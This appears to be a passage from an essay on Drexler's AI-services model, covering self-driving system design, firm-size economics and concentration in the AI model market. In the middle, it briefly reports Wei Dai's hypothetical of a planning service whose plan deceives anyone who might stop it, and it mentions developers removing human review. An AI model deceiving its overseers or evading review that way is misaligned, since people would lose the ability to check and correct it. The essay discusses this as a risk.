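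The results are mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also matched computing budgets and found teams more efficient when their size and settings were well chosen. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of writing programs together with proofs that they work, dividing the same tasks into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but hurt GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. This fits poorly with Drexler's view that the divisions lie in the tasks themselves, although the subgoals of one program are much more closely related than chemistry and Greek.

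### McCluskey's self-driving test

These experiments divide work among general models, so they can't show whether developers do better with one broad model or many narrow ones. McCluskey had suggested looking at self-driving cars. He expected a car's main driving software to contain more than ten independently trained machine learning modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer if Drexler was wrong. In 2019 McCluskey looked briefly for the answer and couldn't find it.

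Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that approach "modular spaghetti" and concludes that fewer, larger models are better. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* identifies three main modules in Waymo's system. One quickly locates objects, another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and a third combines their outputs to choose what the car does. The three are trained together, with error signals passing back through all of them. A separate AI system then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo doesn't say how many models it uses in total, but the number looks far lower than ten.

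Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, though its *AI & Robotics* page still lists 48 networks in a full build of its driving software. That older figure seems to suggest the opposite answer, but the 48 networks need not have been built from 48 separately trained modules. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reports the figure from a talk in which Karpathy described networks with one shared trunk and many outputs.

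Self-driving cars therefore count against Drexler by McCluskey's measure, but that measure treats end-to-end training and modular design as opposites, and Waymo uses both. Its modules exchange learned vectors, as Shah would expect, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says these descriptions help the company validate what the car is about to do. A Waymo executive told the news site Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo because of its head start, and that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing more unified systems.

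Waymo's engineering also resembles Barnett's example. The company adapts one foundation model to drive, simulate traffic and criticise the driving. The resulting models are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their performance. This approach shares the cost of general training across the three tasks and saves on running costs through specialisation. But a critic and a driver adapted from the same model may have the same blind spots.

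### Wide abilities and narrow goals

Drexler's case for safety depends on systems doing bounded tasks, whatever their abilities. Hanson's description of a large, "lumpy" service does not distinguish breadth of ability from breadth of goals, a distinction Shah eventually made. Shah disagreed with Drexler about whether future systems would be modular, but he thought it plausible that even opaque, unified systems would specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans.

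McCluskey's clear example of a narrow goal is a program that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state. His clear example of a broad goal is an agent whose designers want it to maximise a company's share price. Many useful programs fall between these because they need to remember things from one job to the next.

Bounded services can also combine into something less bounded. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Shah why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah answered that neither would have long-term aims if, say, the planner thought for only an hour. Dai replied that an hour might be enough to produce a plan for curing cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah accepted this but still thought the danger would be easier to handle, because the harmful aims would be in a plan that people could read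 and reject. Dai worried that developers in a hurry would remove this human review and optimise the plans for machines to execute.

General models make this problem more pressing. A narrow translator is safe partly because it can't do much else. A general model asked to translate could do many other things, so its safety depends more on its training, instructions and permissions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models can gain broad knowledge without having goals, but that they can also readily play an agent with terrible goals.

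McCluskey suggested that if developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, this should be treated as a warning sign that the services model is failing. Ngo described how that might happen inside a company. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep a human in the role. It might then merge its AI services into a single system and tell it to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

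## How many firms supply AI

The company in Ngo's example ends up with one AI system, but that alone would not reduce the number of firms, since several companies could each sell a general model and compete for the same customers. Economic findings about firm size therefore apply to the size of AI services only to the extent that the same forces shape both.

### Making or buying

Miller and Drexler borrowed the idea of trading costs from Coase, but *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) also explains what stops firms from growing. Organising work inside a firm has costs too, and these rise as managers have more to keep track of. Coase reasoned that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

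From the 1970s on, the economist Oliver Williamson studied which transactions are most costly to leave to the market. He emphasised investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship. Suppose an electricity company builds a power station beside a coal mine. Before building, it could bargain with many mines. Afterwards, coal from other mines is expensive to haul, so the owner of the nearby mine can demand a higher price. A contract that covered every circumstance for thirty years would prevent this, but nobody can write one, so the electricity company may buy the mine. It has no such reason to buy a paper mill, because many firms sell office paper.

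In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson reduces this theory to two conditions. Firms do better to make something themselves than to buy it if they must coordinate it closely with their main decisions, or if they can't easily specify it in a contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, he writes, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

AI developers make some of what they need and buy the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, whose abilities would be hard to specify in advance. But the research group Epoch AI found that they get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, and buyers can measure that in chips and hours. Even so, the developers can't change suppliers at will. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Google, by contrast, designs chips,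 runs data centres and trains models itself.

The theory doesn't predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller. Firms would tend to buy more from other firms if software made contracts cheaper to draft and check, and to make more themselves if software helped managers supervise a huge organisation.

Firms can also become large by shutting out competitors, colluding with them or winning favours from governments. Hanson separates these causes from efficiency. The distinction matters for policy because breaking up a firm may lower prices if it grew by shutting out rivals, but may raise costs if it grew by producing cheaply. Only the efficiency argument also applies to the size of AI services, since lobbying may explain why a company is big but not why one model would do many tasks better than several.

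### A century of American firms

Hanson says that, contrary to Marx, most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge, but he cites no survey or data. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) provides some historical data, using a century of US tax statistics to estimate the largest 1% of corporations' share of all corporate activity.

| Measure | Period | Top 1% at the start | Top 1% at the end |
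|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1931–2018 | 70% | 97% |
| Sales | 1959–2018 | 60% | 80% |
| Net income | 1918–1974 | 60% | 79% |

Each row ranks corporations by the measure it names. Assets are what companies own, so they give most weight to capital-heavy businesses such as banks and utilities. Sales measure how much business passes through a company, including the value of materials it bought from others. The net income series covers only corporations that made a profit. Concentration rose by all three measures, and not only because more tiny firms were counted, since the top 1% also gained relative to the rest of the top 10%.

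Marx was therefore right about the direction, at least for the United States, but the data don't show a few firms running everything. The country had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% was about 58,000 firms. Even the top 0.1%, whose share of assets reached 88% in 2018, was several thousand firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top twenty, tend to find weaker trends.

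National concentration can also rise while customers gain more choice. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. If ten towns of equal size each have one independently owned bakery, each bakery has 10% of the national market, so the national index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. Within each town, the index is 100² = 10,000. If two chains replace these bakeries and split the trade equally in each town, the national index rises to 2 × 50² = 5,000 and the local one falls to the same figure. Something like this may have happened in the United States. Kwon and colleagues point out that concentration in particular products or places may fall as large firms expand into more markets.

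The measured change in concentration also depends on the dates compared. One comment under Hanson's post specifies a comparison of 1890 with 1960, and another describes concentration as modestly higher than in 1960. The top 1%'s share of sales rose by twenty percentage points after 1959, which is more than a modest increase. The big change in manufacturing came earlier. The hundred largest manufacturers held about 20% of the industry's assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s. Services and retail became more concentrated mainly after the 1970s.

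These figures don't show whether efficiency or market power made firms large. Profit as a share of sales shows no long-run trend, which is hard to reconcile with a steady growth in monopoly power, though it doesn't rule out such power in particular industries. In a working-paper version, Kwon and colleagues judged that stronger economies of scale fitted the long-run rise in concentration, and found that industries with larger increases in concentration also grew faster. The figures also aren't an exact test of Hanson's claim, which concerns unregulated firms, because the United States has had antitrust laws since 1890. Firms might have grown larger without those laws, or other regulation might have helped them grow. The record does weaken Hanson's use of history as reassurance, because the industries that invested most in research and information technology tended to concentrate most, according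 to another version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues.

### Why there may be few model developers

Training a leading foundation model has a high fixed cost, which a developer pays before selling anything. Barnett argued in 2023 that only a few firms could therefore supply such models, although many others might adapt them into specialised services. He also thought that a developer a hundredfold behind the leader would have practically no market share.

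The number of AI firms a market can support depends on the fixed cost of development relative to what customers will pay. Suppose each firm must spend $10 billion to develop a new generation of models, and customers pay a total of $50 billion more than it costs to run them. At most five equal firms can then recover their costs. If both amounts grow tenfold, the limit is still five. Price competition would lower the limit by shrinking the $50 billion, and cheaper training methods would raise it by shrinking the $10 billion.

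The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a test of Barnett's hundredfold figure. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that OpenAI used about 115 times as much computation to train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used to train V3. Yet in Du's figures, DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13% within eighteen months. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) put DeepSeek's share of business use at only 1% in mid-2025, close to what Barnett would predict. The two measures cover different users and dates, so they don't settle whether Barnett is right. But DeepSeek's low costs show that raw computation is a poor guide to how far behind a developer is.

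### How concentrated the model market is

Du calculates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the four largest suppliers fell from about 95% to 81%. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using a cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. US regulators lowered that cut-off to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by the newer standard.

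Other measures agree less about who leads. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%. Together with DeepSeek's 1%, those shares give an index of 2,131, and the remaining 13% could add at most 169. But in a survey of large companies by another investment firm, a16z, OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models, which alone adds 3,136 to the index. A single index for "the AI market" can mislead, because usage differs from spending and large companies are not typical customers.

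AI suppliers' market positions have also changed quickly. The expense-management company Ramp tracks which of its business customers pay for AI. In October 2025, 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Kharazian also found that the share paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had risen by more than two percentage points in a month to 6.3%.

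A business can count toward more than one of these adoption rates. Since 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both leaders. Paying both makes it easier to use one supplier as leverage in bargaining with the other. But these customers may still divide their work unevenly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of models through Microsoft's cloud and found that most firms using several models put more than 90% of their use on one.

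### Prices, switching and open-weight models

Demirer and colleagues also examined OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of use there at some point during 2025, and the leading model usually led for only a few months. The price of a given level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold since 2023. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) fell 21% in one month in autumn 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two leading firms were cutting prices and that software engineers were moving towards OpenAI's cheaper models.

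Falling prices alone don't prove strong competition, because costs have fallen too. DeepSeek's entry into the market for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is better evidence. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for its o1 model. Du infers that OpenAI's price had reflected market power, not cost. That goes a little too far, since DeepSeek had a cheaper design and might have accepted thin margins, but OpenAI clearly couldn't count on keeping its price without a competitor undercutting it.

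DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models and 10 developers of closed models on OpenRouter by December 2025. The number of closed-model developers had not changed since April. Ninety companies ran models for customers, and fourteen open models each had at least ten companies competing to run them. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability.

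Yet customers used open models for less than 30% of tokens. Even among open models, the top five families accounted for 87.4% of demand in the data from Li, He and colleagues' *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). Ramp's business customers adopted open models even more slowly. In June 2026, 5.8% of those buying AI used platforms that offer many open and Chinese models, and 96.4% of that group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

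Customers may stay with expensive models because those models are better in ways that tests miss. *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter, suggests that businesses pay more where mistakes are costly and use cheap models for high-volume work. Switching costs may also keep customers in place, though Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of moving between the two companies' coding tools minimal. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that conversation histories and personal settings don't move easily, but describes a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that switching costs can grow even while token prices fall, as companies build their software around one supplier's tools and stored memory. But a cheap alternative can restrain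 prices even if few customers switch to it, and the same paper cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices set the standard in China even for users who never switched.

The market for finished products has many more suppliers. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least fifty AI products with annual revenue above $100 million. Some are the models themselves, and many are applications for particular departments or industries. This fits Barnett's expectation that specialised services would depend on a few general models. For example, a business might be able to choose among twenty AI legal assistants, most of which run on models from two companies.

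Those companies depend in turn on the owners of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world total, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Google and Meta labs together probably used less than half. No model developer controlled most of the capacity, but even successful ones relied on firms that could also compete with them. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power and resells its models, but also sells its own.

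### Hanson's proposals for keeping firms small

Hanson lists four legal and regulatory advantages of large technology firms that he would reduce, but doesn't say how much difference each change would make.

A patent pool is an agreement among patent holders to license their inventions together. Members can use it to keep newcomers out, but it can also help small firms, which may prefer one licence to fifty separate negotiations, so an outright ban could hurt them. Patents seem to matter little in the AI market. Google published the transformer and competitors built on it, and Demirer and colleagues name data, computing resources and expertise as the limits on competition among closed models.

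The fixed costs of complying with regulation are a more convincing concern. A $10 million audit costs 10% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that takes in $10 billion. Governments can reduce the larger company's advantage by exempting small suppliers or scaling the requirements to the risk. Compliance is unlikely to be the main barrier for developers of leading models. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and a newcomer able to pay for comparable training could probably afford the audit. Hanson's point applies better to small companies that build specialised services.

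Hanson next targets taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them. Suppose a law firm pays a 5% tax whenever it buys a $100 AI service. An outside supplier has to be at least $5 cheaper than the firm's own staff to win the work. In a chain of ten suppliers that each pay the tax on what they buy, the taxes add up, and the suppliers can avoid them by merging. A value-added tax largely solves this problem by letting businesses reclaim the tax they paid on their purchases. Kwon and colleagues explain a related incentive in American tax law, under which sales between affiliates create no tax when a corporate group files a single return. Targeting these taxes and rules suits Drexler's model well, because a world of many small services would involve a lot of trade.

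Common-carrier rules require the owner of a network to serve all customers on similar terms. Many governments have applied them to railways and telephone companies. Hanson thinks the lack of such rules in new network industries encourages large firms. In AI, the rules would make most sense for cloud computing, where a few owners supply developers they also compete with. Forbidding these owners to favour their own models would protect independent developers from losing access or paying more. It might also discourage investment in data centres, and it would need an exception for safety, since a supplier that must serve everybody can't refuse a customer who is building something dangerous.

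Barnett argues that the cost of training causes concentration, and none of the four proposals lowers that cost. Open-weight models address the problem more directly, because a company can build a service on one without training its own. They also make harmful uses harder to stop, since the developer can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

The main argument against keeping AI firms small is that a few large ones are easier to oversee. Inspectors could regularly visit ten developers of closed models, but they could hardly visit everyone who runs an open one. Barnett saw concentration as helpful for this reason, but he also expected a flaw in one foundation model to spread to the many services built on it. He thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. Hanson's concern about political influence further weakens the case for a few large firms. A government can easily find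 a giant firm, but may struggle to regulate one it depends on for expertise, tax revenue or its own AI systems.
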